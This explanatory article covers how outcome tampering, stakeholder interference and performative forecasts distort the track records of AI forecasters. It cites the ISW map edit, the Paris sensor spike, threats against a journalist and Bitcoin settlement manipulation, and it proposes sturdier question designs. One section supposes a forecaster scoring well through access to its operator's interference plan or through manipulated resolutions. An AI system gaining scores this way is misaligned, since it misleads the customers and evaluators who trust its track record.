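# Scoring AI forecasters when outcomes are manipulated or the forecast changes them

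## What a forecasting score assumes about outcomes

A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a government falls before June. One outcome cannot show whether the forecast was good, since rain may follow a careful 70% forecast or a lucky guess. People who judge forecasters therefore record many forecasts, wait for the outcomes and compute a score. This scored history is the forecaster's track record. A credential is a public statement, based on that track record, that people can trust the forecaster for certain stated uses.

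Many forecasters are now AI systems. Typically, a company builds software around one or more large language models to search for news, break the question into smaller ones and combine the answers into a probability. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system will want to see its track record, and so needs to know the assumptions behind its scores.

### From question to score

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a public benchmark of the same name, prints one of the benchmark's questions in full. Forecasters had to give the probability that the daily average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a given later date than on the day the forecast was due. They saw a recent reading, 17.95 °C, and answered for eight dates, from 28 July 2024 to July 2034.

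The question's stated resolution source, the record that decides the outcome, is a temperature series from the French weather service, republished by the data site DBnomics. The resolver applies the question's rules to that source. Here it is a program that runs every night and compares two numbers. ForecastBench also takes questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For these, it adopts the outcome the platform declares, so the resolver may be a company's staff or, for some disputes on Polymarket, holders of a crypto token, who vote.

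Suppose an AI forecaster gave an 80% chance that 28 July would be warmer, and the series shows that it was. The program records a 1 and scores the forecast against it. That 1 depends on a thermometer in Abbeville, the weather service's processing and DBnomics' copy of the data. Agencies also revise their data, and ForecastBench always resolves to the latest available value, so a score can change long after the day being forecast.

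### Why the usual scores reward honesty

The most common score is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A track record is the average score over many questions, and lower is better. The 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the day was warmer and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it was not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

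The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. The same forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the day is warmer and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 otherwise. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99.9% and is wrong scores almost 1 under the Brier score but 6.9 under the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit.

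Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the forecaster believes the chance is p and reports f, it expects

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²
= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when f = p.

Some sensible-looking scores reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, explains this problem but proposes a score that partly shares it. Its Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, gives perfect foresight 100% and constant 50% forecasts 50%. The paper describes the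 index as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to plain distance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded the error. Its rankings do not change, because the index puts forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

Calibration is a separate test, and a calibrated forecaster's 70% events happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. If an event happens on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. If another forecaster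 says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and the event happens at those rates, that forecaster is equally calibrated but scores 0.09.

### Two assumptions and three ways they fail

The proof above makes two assumptions. The first is that o is what really happened. If the record can be wrong, the rule still rewards honesty, but about the probability that the source will show a yes rather than the probability of the event. The second is that p stays fixed as f varies, which is true only if publishing the forecast doesn't change the chance of the event.

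These assumptions can fail. Suppose an AI forecaster is asked whether the river gauge in the town of Harle will read 4 metres or more at any time in March. On 1 March it publishes a probability of 80%. The official gauge record for the month peaks at 3.8 metres, so the resolver declares a no and the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.64. Quite different events could have led to that score.

*The record is false.* The river did reach 4.1 metres, but silt had blocked the sensor, or someone who had bet on "no" had tampered with it. The forecaster should have scored 0.04. If other evidence of the flood survives, such as photographs or readings from a second gauge downstream, someone can find and correct the error.

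*Someone with a stake changes the event.* A trader who has bet heavily against a flood pays the keeper of an upstream reservoir to hold water back, and the river actually peaks at 3.8 metres. The gauge and the resolver are both correct, so the data contain no error. Whether the forecaster deserves its score of 0.64 is arguable. The question was about the river's level, whatever the cause, so a very good forecaster might have allowed for bribery. But anyone who reads the score as a measure of skill at predicting floods will be misled.

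*The forecast itself changes the event.* Nobody has bet on the flood, but the reservoir's operator reads the 80% forecast and empties part of the reservoir in the first week of March to make room for the rain. The town doesn't flood, so the forecast scores 0.64, even though it may have been the best one available and may have saved the town. If the forecaster had published 10%, the operator would have done nothing, the town would probably have flooded, and the forecast would have scored 0.81. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it is about. An accurate performative forecast has to be a fixed point, a number that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it.

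Any of these failures can also make a forecaster look better than it is, and they can occur together. If the company behind the forecaster holds the bet, or if traders copy its published numbers, it is hard to distinguish a stakeholder's interference from the forecast's own influence.

A single outcome can change the average score of a short track record a good deal. The forecasting company Good Judgment scored forecasts for 16 US Senate races the day after the November 2026 election, while Alaska was still undecided. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), its own forecasters would average 0.086 if the Democrat won Alaska and 0.108 if the Republican did (lower scores are better). Polymarket's prices would average 0.101 or 0.130. Good Judgment would have the better score either way, but the difference Alaska made to each average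 was larger than the 0.015 gap between the two averages if the Democrat won.

### How good AI forecasters have become

For a long time few people acted on published probabilities, so these problems mostly concerned specialists. Cheap, accurate AI forecasts change that. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI could make probability forecasts a tool for everyone (*Tetlock Among the Machines*). The more people act on a forecaster's numbers, the more likely those numbers are to change events, and a forecaster with a valuable credential has a reason to care how each question resolves.

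ForecastBench is the main benchmark comparing AI systems with human forecasters. It now runs a new round every two weeks, with 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, and the two types count equally towards the overall score (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Software generates the dataset questions from templates, using ACLED (a database of political violence and protest), the economic series on DBnomics and FRED, Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. The market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One dataset question from September 2025 asked whether, according to Wikipedia, the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later, so the outcome depended on what a page edited by volunteers showed that day.

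The human standard comes from superforecasters, people whom earlier tournaments had identified as unusually accurate. In July 2024, 39 of them answered questions from a set of 200. Karger and colleagues reported an average Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast, against 0.122 for the best language model. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark.

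In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reached a similar conclusion about several systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, a first for any model. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind gave 0.14 to 0.16. Values that high mean the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they do not establish it. The institute cautioned that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison is a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

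Within days, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares AI that keeps improving with human performance measured in 2024, that the superforecasters worked largely alone, and that many "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are really database look-ups. The first objection is sound, but the second is overstated, because about halfway through the nine-day exercise the organisers let the superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts. Good Judgment's earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says that the benchmark asks only yes-or-no questions, while most clients need a distribution over several outcomes or a range of values.

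Good Judgment's most serious charge is copying. Systems on the main leaderboard can see a market price for each market question, and Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than that, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest to doing so. Copying alone therefore does not explain Cassi's position, and the superforecasters could also see the price.

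More recent evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares its professional forecasters with bots on the same questions every season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the margin was 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places. This comparison doesn't rely on extrapolating from 2024, and it agrees with ForecastBench. Alexander goes a little further and writes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, while its skill at conditional ones ("if this party wins, will the economy shrink?") remains unproven. The institute had promised a new superforecaster round on ForecastBench for autumn 2026, but no results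 had appeared by early December.

When forecasters' scores are this close, one wrongly recorded outcome can change their ranking. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question. By Dominus's figures, the superforecasters' adjusted score is based on 57 resolved questions and trails Cassi's by 0.0047. If one of those outcomes had been wrongly recorded as a no, on a question where the superforecasters' forecast was 15 percentage points above the market's, the error would have worsened their score by 2 × 0.15 / 57, or 0.0053, which is more than Cassi's lead.

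## Choosing outcomes that are costly to tamper with

One wrong outcome can change a ranking, so anyone building a track record should start by choosing questions whose outcomes are not worth changing. Before accepting a question, its writer should ask what it would take to change the recorded outcome, who would gain, and how soon somebody would notice.

An inequality makes the test more exact. Suppose a trader holds N contracts that each pay $1 if the record shows a yes, and can do something that raises the chance of a recorded yes by Δ. On average, that is worth NΔ dollars to the trader. Against this stand the cost of the action, C, and the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection, q, times the penalty, F. Tampering pays if

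NΔ > C + qF.

Suppose a trader holds 50,000 contracts that each pay $1 on a yes, and could raise the chance of a yes from 10% to 60% by paying somebody $5,000. This would raise the expected value of the contracts by $25,000. If the trader expects a 10% chance of a $100,000 fine, the expected cost of tampering is $15,000, including the payment, so tampering is profitable. At a 25% chance of the fine, the expected cost rises to $30,000 and tampering loses money on average.

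The timing of detection also matters. If somebody notices a false reading before the resolver declares the outcome, the resolver can ignore it, and Δ falls to almost nothing. If they notice a week later, the trader may face a penalty but may also have kept the money, and every forecaster who answered the question has a wrong score until someone corrects it.

A question that is safe today can become unsafe without any change to its wording. ForecastBench's question about the temperature in Abbeville depends on one weather station, so C may be low, but hardly anyone gains from a false reading there. If a betting site listed a contract on that station's readings, N could rise from almost nothing to thousands of dollars overnight. The amount of money in related markets is therefore worth checking when a question opens and again before it resolves.

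### A map, a thermometer and a reporter

In November 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The market relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a Russian advance on the town, the bet resolved, and then the advance vanished from the map. Users had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to make up to 33,000% if it resolved yes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

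In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) called the edit unauthorised, apologised, and said the change was gone before the normal workflow began on 16 November. The motive is inferred from the timing, and accounts of the timing differ slightly. 404 Media puts the false advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while ISW dates the edit to the following night, US Eastern time. ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website on 18 November, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the employee. ISW confirmed neither a firing nor an internal investigation. Its statement doesn't mention betting, but ISW told 404 Media that it had never agreed to the use of its maps to settle bets and strongly objected to it.

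Polymarket reportedly settled bets on Paris temperatures with a single sensor near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport. Mealha reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that on 6 April 2026 the sensor's reading rose by 4 °C in twelve minutes and crossed 22 °C, while other sources showed different figures. One user had bet heavily on a reading above 21 °C when most people expected 18 °C, and made almost €30,000. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) dates a second spike to 15 April, although Mealha dates it to 19 April. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month.

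Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a criminal complaint about tampering with a data system. It told DL News that it had physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor's data, which makes an innocent fault less likely. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that a French weather association suspects a betting scam. Nobody has publicly established who did it or how. The method in the headlines comes from speculation on a forum, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and the trader who drew attention has deleted the account. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national cybercrime police, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, a notice from ANJ, the French gambling regulator. The authorities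 do not appear to have announced an arrest, a charge or the end of the inquiry.

Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, so it still relied on a single source. It did not cancel the contracts or refund the bets.

In the third case, the source was a journalist, and he didn't change his report. On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile exploded in a forest about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported it in a short item. Bettors had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile didn't count. Fabian (2026) describes what followed in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*. Strangers asked him to "correct" the report to say that only fragments had fallen. Someone circulated a forged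 email in which he agreed to do so. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade him. Finally, a man claiming that the report would cost his side $900,000 sent Fabian messages with details of his family and a deadline.

According to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Fabian considered changing the report but stood by it and went to the police. The Post reviewed one of the threatening messages. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. Israeli police opened an investigation, which also appears to have led to no publicly announced arrest or charge.

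In the inequality, C was tiny in every case. An ISW employee with access could redraw a front line in minutes, and Fabian could have reworded a liveblog entry in seconds. The ease of tampering had been harmless while nobody had much to gain from it. The betting markets raised N to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more without raising C or q. The people who ran the sources bore the risk, and at least one of them had not consented to it.

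Both the missile and the map cases also involved facts that very few people could check. Almost nobody except the bettors cared whether a warhead or interception debris had hit an empty forest, so few other outlets had reason to look into it. Fabian received an email complaining that an Indian news site was already quoting his account. A resolver who counted both reports would have counted Fabian's account twice.

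A wrongly resolved question can make a forecaster's score much worse. An AI system that gave Myrnohrad's capture a 2% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.0004 on the true outcome, but 0.96 on the outcome that Polymarket declared.

### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

These cases are anecdotes, and each leaves something unproved. The best statistical evidence comes from a market where bettors can change the outcome without falsifying the record of it. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Anyone can trade Bitcoin, so someone holding the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price above or below where it started.

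Dai, Jia and Yu looked for this behaviour in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). They combined the public blockchain record of every Polymarket trade with trading data from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket had any of these short contracts, with the 56 days after the five-minute contract launched on 12 February 2026. They divided each five-minute window into thirty ten-second slices and compared the last slice with the first 25.

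The contract settles using an oracle, a system that reports real-world outcomes to a blockchain-based market. This oracle combines prices from many exchanges rather than using Binance's price. Pushing the price on one large exchange still moves the others, because traders quickly buy where the price is lower and sell where it is higher. This keeps the prices within a few hundredths of a percent of one another. Binance's price finished on the same side of the line as the official outcome about 85% of the time.

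Bitcoin's price typically changes by less than 0.07% over a five-minute window, so a very small price move in the last few seconds can be enough to change the outcome. A manipulator therefore doesn't need to outweigh the whole window's trading, which in the median window was about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

After the launch, net order flow on Binance (the gap between buyer-initiated and seller-initiated trading) was 50% higher in the final ten seconds, relative to the rest of the window, than it had been before. Price movements were 15% larger. About a tenth of the final move then reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened in 2025. If traders had been acting on real news, the price would have stayed at its new level.

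The pattern was strongest where a push could decide the result. In about 6% of windows, the contract was still priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The last-second jump in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed. Polymarket's market makers, the firms and individuals who stand ready to buy and sell, seem to have anticipated this. They offered to trade about 64% less near the market price in the closing seconds of these windows, relative to the others.

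**How often a near-certain outcome flipped.** The researchers then ranked the windows by the size of their final burst of trading relative to a typical slice of the same window, and labelled the top tenth (1,613 windows) "manipulated". These windows tended to fall overnight and at weekends, when fewer people trade and a given sum moves the price further. The table shows how often the less likely side won when the burst went in its favour. The right-hand columns cover August to October 2026, after Polymarket began settling on an average price.

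| Market's probability for the favourite | Underdog won, normal windows (Feb–Apr) | Underdog won, push in its favour (Feb–Apr) | Underdog won, normal windows (Aug–Oct) | Underdog won, push in its favour (Aug–Oct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% | 2% | 2.5% |

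In the spring, a side priced at a 90% chance or higher lost about a third of the time when a large burst of trading went against it. Someone who bought the underdog at 8 cents at such a time would on average have got back more than four times the stake.

The comparison with normal windows probably exaggerates the effect of deliberate pushing. Any burst of buying or selling against the favourite makes an upset more likely, whatever the motive, and some of these bursts must have been ordinary trading. But deliberate pushing better explains why the moves reversed and why they clustered where the contract was still undecided than ordinary trading does.

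Dai and colleagues classed a wallet (a trading account on the blockchain) as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they gained $8.2 million in manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. In the manipulated windows, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million.

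These figures are weaker evidence than the trading patterns. With so many wallets, some would have made $2,000 in those windows by luck, and selecting wallets by profit will always produce a profitable group. The researchers acknowledge that they identify manipulators by profit, not intent.

The late trading could have been hedging rather than manipulation. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. That buying might push the price above the level at which the contracts pay out, without anyone intending it.

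Dai and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting hedging as the explanation. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet bursts overturned one favourite in three in those windows. Second, market makers' exposure built up steadily over the five minutes, but the matching Bitcoin purchases stayed close to zero until late in the window and then came in a rush. Hedging could still account for some late trading in near-even windows, where market makers have real exposure, but it can't easily explain the upsets.

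Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract launched earlier, in October 2025, and settled in the same way as the five-minute contract. Final order flow rose by about 7% when it settled, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and the researchers found no reversal. Because traders might behave unusually at every quarter of an hour, the researchers subtracted the pattern at the same clock times before the contract existed.

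In the researchers' model, each order moves the price a step up or down, and a last-second push decides the outcome only if the steps have nearly cancelled out. Length should help because this becomes less likely as orders accumulate. If a fifth of orders come from traders who know which way the price should go and the rest are random, the chance that buys and sells exactly balance is 48% after two orders, 12% after twenty and 1% after a hundred.

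Window length may not fully explain the difference between 50% and 7%. If a price moves at random, tripling the window widens its typical movement by a factor of only about 1.7, which should make near-ties about 40% rarer, a much smaller change. The fifteen-minute figures come from before February 2026, when fewer traders may have known the trick.

The researchers posted a first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in July. Polymarket then announced that it would stop settling on the price at a single instant. From 14 August, the five-minute contract used the average price over 60 seconds at both the start and the end. Pushing the price for ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much.

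Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days after it. Final order flow was 30% above the 2025 baseline before and 13% above it after. The extra burst in near-even windows and the reversals there disappeared. As the table shows, pushes against the favourite no longer won unusually often. The researchers reapplied their profit rule to the earlier 79 days and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. The same wallets made $8,000 in the later period. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the rule had selected them for their past winnings. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had instead spread their trades over the whole minute.

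The change in order flow is the paper's most convincing result. People trading on news about Bitcoin have no reason to care how Polymarket calculates a settlement price, yet the extra last-second trading disappeared from the undecided windows when the calculation changed.

### Why older studies were less worried

Earlier research had mostly concluded that manipulation does little harm to prediction markets. Dai and colleagues cite Rhode and Strumpf (2008), who found that documented attempts to manipulate real markets moved prices only briefly. Hanson and Oprea (2009) showed in a model that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. If a manipulator pays 60 cents for a contract worth 40, traders who know its value can profit by selling to them, which gives people a reason to become well informed. In laboratory markets, too, other traders expected biased orders and discounted them.

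Those results are about manipulating the forecast. A rich supporter may push a candidate's price up for an afternoon, but the votes decide who wins, and traders who sold at the inflated price make a profit. This incentive to correct the price works because the manipulator can't change the outcome.

The Bitcoin manipulators were changing the outcome itself. Their price moves also faded quickly, much as the older research would predict, but the contract had settled by the time part of each move had faded ten seconds later. Anyone who had bet on the other side had lost, and correcting the Bitcoin price earned them nothing on the contract. Both findings can hold because a temporary distortion does far more harm when the outcome is recorded while it lasts than when the outcome comes from elsewhere.

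A forecasting benchmark can have the same problem even when its outcomes are safe from tampering. If it compares forecasters with a market price taken at one fixed moment, anyone who briefly moves the price at that moment makes the market look better or worse than it was, which distorts every forecaster's comparison with it.

### When the forecaster has a stake

Economists had studied outcome manipulation well before these markets grew large. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, considered companies whose employees bet on results that they can affect, and worked out how much manipulation to expect and what it does to prices. A stripped-down version of the problem gives the main idea. Suppose an employee holds N contracts on a project finishing on time, and can raise its chance of doing so by e at a cost of ½ke², where a larger k means that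 the outcome is harder to move. The employee wants to maximise

Ne − ½ke²,

and does best with e = N/k. Doubling the stake doubles the interference, and making the outcome twice as hard to move halves it. Here the employee's bet happens to help the company. An employee who had bet on a delay would have the same reason to cause one.

Other traders can work this out too. If the project had a 50% chance of success and they expect the employee to add 10 percentage points, they will pay 60 cents. That price accurately forecasts an outcome that the bet helped to produce, but it no longer shows how likely the project was to succeed without the market.

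Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, worked out which proper scoring rules let an organiser pay for forecasts without ever rewarding sabotage. They also proved that, with n forecasters, the organiser may in the worst case have to pay on the order of n times as much as it would without this protection. Roughly, if any of the n people could do the damage, each needs a separate reason not to.

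An AI forecaster's operator can benefit from a changed outcome even if it never bets. If the forecast was f, changing the recorded outcome from no to yes improves the Brier score on that question by 2f − 1, which is 0.8 for a 90% forecast. In a track record of 57 questions, that would improve the average by 0.014, about three times the leading AI system's margin over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. A company that hopes to use a ranking to sell its forecaster might value one such change more than any bet.

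If the operator does bet, its forecaster can also look more skilful than it is. Suppose a market gives an event an 8% chance, and the operator plans interference that would raise the true chance to 34%. A forecaster with access to the plan forecasts 34%. Its expected Brier score is then better than the market's by (0.34 − 0.08)², or about 0.07, on every such question. The forecasts are honest and, over many questions, will be well calibrated. But their advantage comes from access to the plan, so a customer who relies on the forecaster for anything else will be disappointed. A forecaster without that access would get a worse score than it deserved.

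Users' positions also matter and are harder to trace. If thousands of subscribers bet on the same side of a market because of the same forecast, they all gain from the same outcome, and any one of them could threaten a reporter or interfere with an instrument. The man who threatened Fabian claimed that dozens of wealthy people stood to lose money. An operator can't vouch for all its customers, but it can avoid scoring its system on questions where a popular market depends on a source that is easy to tamper with.

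Whoever keeps the track record should therefore ask which questions the operator, its staff and its largest customers have traded on, and report the scores on those questions separately. If the forecaster leads only on those questions, its lead may have come from something other than forecasting skill.

### Writing a sturdier question

A question writer can't do much about how much other people bet, but can make the outcome more expensive to change.

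**Several independent sources are harder to tamper with than one.** With the median of three thermometers, a single false reading can't take the result outside the range of the other two. Doing that requires tampering with two thermometers, which roughly doubles C and raises q. If each act carries an independent 20% chance of detection, two carry 36%. The sources have to be independent for this to work. Several exchanges linked by fast traders gave the Bitcoin contract little protection, and several news sites that repeat one reporter don't help much either. For a war map, the writer could require agreement between ISW and a rival that does its own research. If they disagree, someone has to decide, such as a staff member or, as on Polymarket, token holders who vote.

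**Average.** A brief spike can settle a question about whether the temperature passes 22 °C, but it hardly affects the day's average. If a reading were 4 °C too high for half an hour, the daily average would rise by less than 0.1 °C. ForecastBench's question about Abbeville already has this protection because it uses the daily average. Averaging changes the question, though, and people who care about flood peaks or heat records may not want a daily average. An average over an hour or two keeps most of what they care about. If even a short average is unsuitable, the organiser can wait until after the event and then randomly choose the moment that will count, as Dai and colleagues suggest for asset prices.

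**Longer time spans and numeric questions reduce the effect of small manipulations.** Over a month, a price or a front line usually moves far enough that a small push at the end won't change the answer. When a yes-or-no question is nearly tied, a change of a hundredth of a degree can change the outcome from no to yes. The question writer can instead ask for the number itself and score the forecaster's whole range of estimates, so that a small change in the record usually makes a small change in the score. Good Judgment wants benchmarks to ask such numeric questions because its clients need the answers, but these questions are also less tempting to manipulate.

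A question can be resolved after the source has had time to correct errors. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) removed a false advance from its map before the next working day began. ISW now puts a note on the map while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final, so a question can specify the first final map after the deadline. For official statistics, the question writer can set a date, such as 30 days after the event, and use whatever value the source shows then. ForecastBench always uses the latest value, which also catches later corrections but leaves the outcome open to change indefinitely.

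If a score is delayed by a year, it may describe a system that nobody uses any more, because developers replace AI models every few months. Delay also doesn't help when the event itself has changed. An hour after a five-minute Bitcoin contract closed, a careful reviewer would still have found the settlement price correct.

The question about the town of Harle can combine these choices. It originally asked whether one river gauge would read 4 metres or more at any time in March. A revised version would ask whether the river's level at Harle will average at least 4 metres over any two hours in March, taking the median of three separately maintained gauges and using the data as they stand on 30 April. Neither silt in one sensor nor ten minutes of tampering with it would then determine the answer. The keeper of the upstream reservoir could still take a bribe and hold the water back. If large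 sums depend on the river's level and one person controls it, the writer should choose a different question.

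## How disputed outcomes are decided

People can agree about what happened and still disagree about whether it meets a question's terms. In April 2026, Garrick Wilhelm bet $567 on Polymarket that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. According to *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), Polymarket leaves such disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, most of them anonymous. Its rival Kalshi has its own staff decide.

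### From a proposal to a vote

UMA's oracle is "optimistic", which means that it accepts a proposed outcome unless somebody objects. Polymarket's *Resolution*, a page of its documentation, describes the process:

1. A proposer submits an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome is final and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
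3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which anyone can challenge in turn.
4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. They debate it on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours. They can choose yes, no, "too early" or "unknown", which pays 50 cents on every contract.

The winner of a challenge gets back their own bond and receives half of the other side's. A disputed market usually takes four to six days to resolve, and trading continues in the meantime.

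The bonds discourage idle challenges, but not challenges by people with large bets. Someone with no bet gains $375 if a challenge succeeds and loses $750 if it fails, so they need better than a two-in-three chance of winning to expect a profit. A trader holding 50,000 contracts that would otherwise become worthless gains more than $50,000 from a successful challenge, so a 1.5% chance is enough.

Until August 2025, anyone could propose an outcome. UMA's token holders then approved a new version of the oracle that accepts proposals only from a list of approved addresses. According to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025), the first list had 37 addresses, belonging to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs (the company behind UMA) and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. The aim was to stop inexperienced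 people from proposing outcomes too early, which could delay a market by up to four days. Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to everyone, which seems to be out of date. Anyone can still challenge a proposal, and the reform didn't change the vote.

### Why voters follow the majority

Each token carries one vote. Voters have to lock up, or "stake", their tokens, and those who vote with the minority lose part of their stake to those in the majority (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). UMA has no independent record of the correct answer, so in practice voters are penalized for disagreeing with the majority, although Polymarket describes this as a penalty for incorrect votes.

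Suppose a voter thinks there is a chance m that the majority will vote no. Each staked token earns r for a vote with the majority and loses s for a vote against it. The expected gain from voting no, minus the expected gain from voting yes, is

[mr − (1 − m)s] − [(1 − m)r − ms]
= (2m − 1)(r + s).

This is positive whenever m is above one half, so the voter does best by voting no if the majority will probably vote no, even when certain that the right answer is yes.

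The argument for this design is that strangers who can't coordinate will usually expect one another to tell the truth, because it is the easiest answer for everyone to guess. This is persuasive when the answer is clear, such as who won a football match. When the answer is unclear, voters look for other clues about how the majority will vote, such as an earlier ruling or a large holder's declared vote.

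Devor describes a $12 million market on whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. When reporters asked, Trump said the two had spoken about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation in March. On 29 March a voter with about 10% of the votes announced on Discord that they would vote yes. The market's probability of yes climbed as high as 96.5%, with no fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to no.

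Buying votes can also pay. Suppose a trader buys N contracts at c dollars each and X tokens at P dollars each. After the vote the trader resells the tokens, losing a fraction d of what they cost. If the tokens win the vote, the scheme makes money when

N(1 − c) > dXP.

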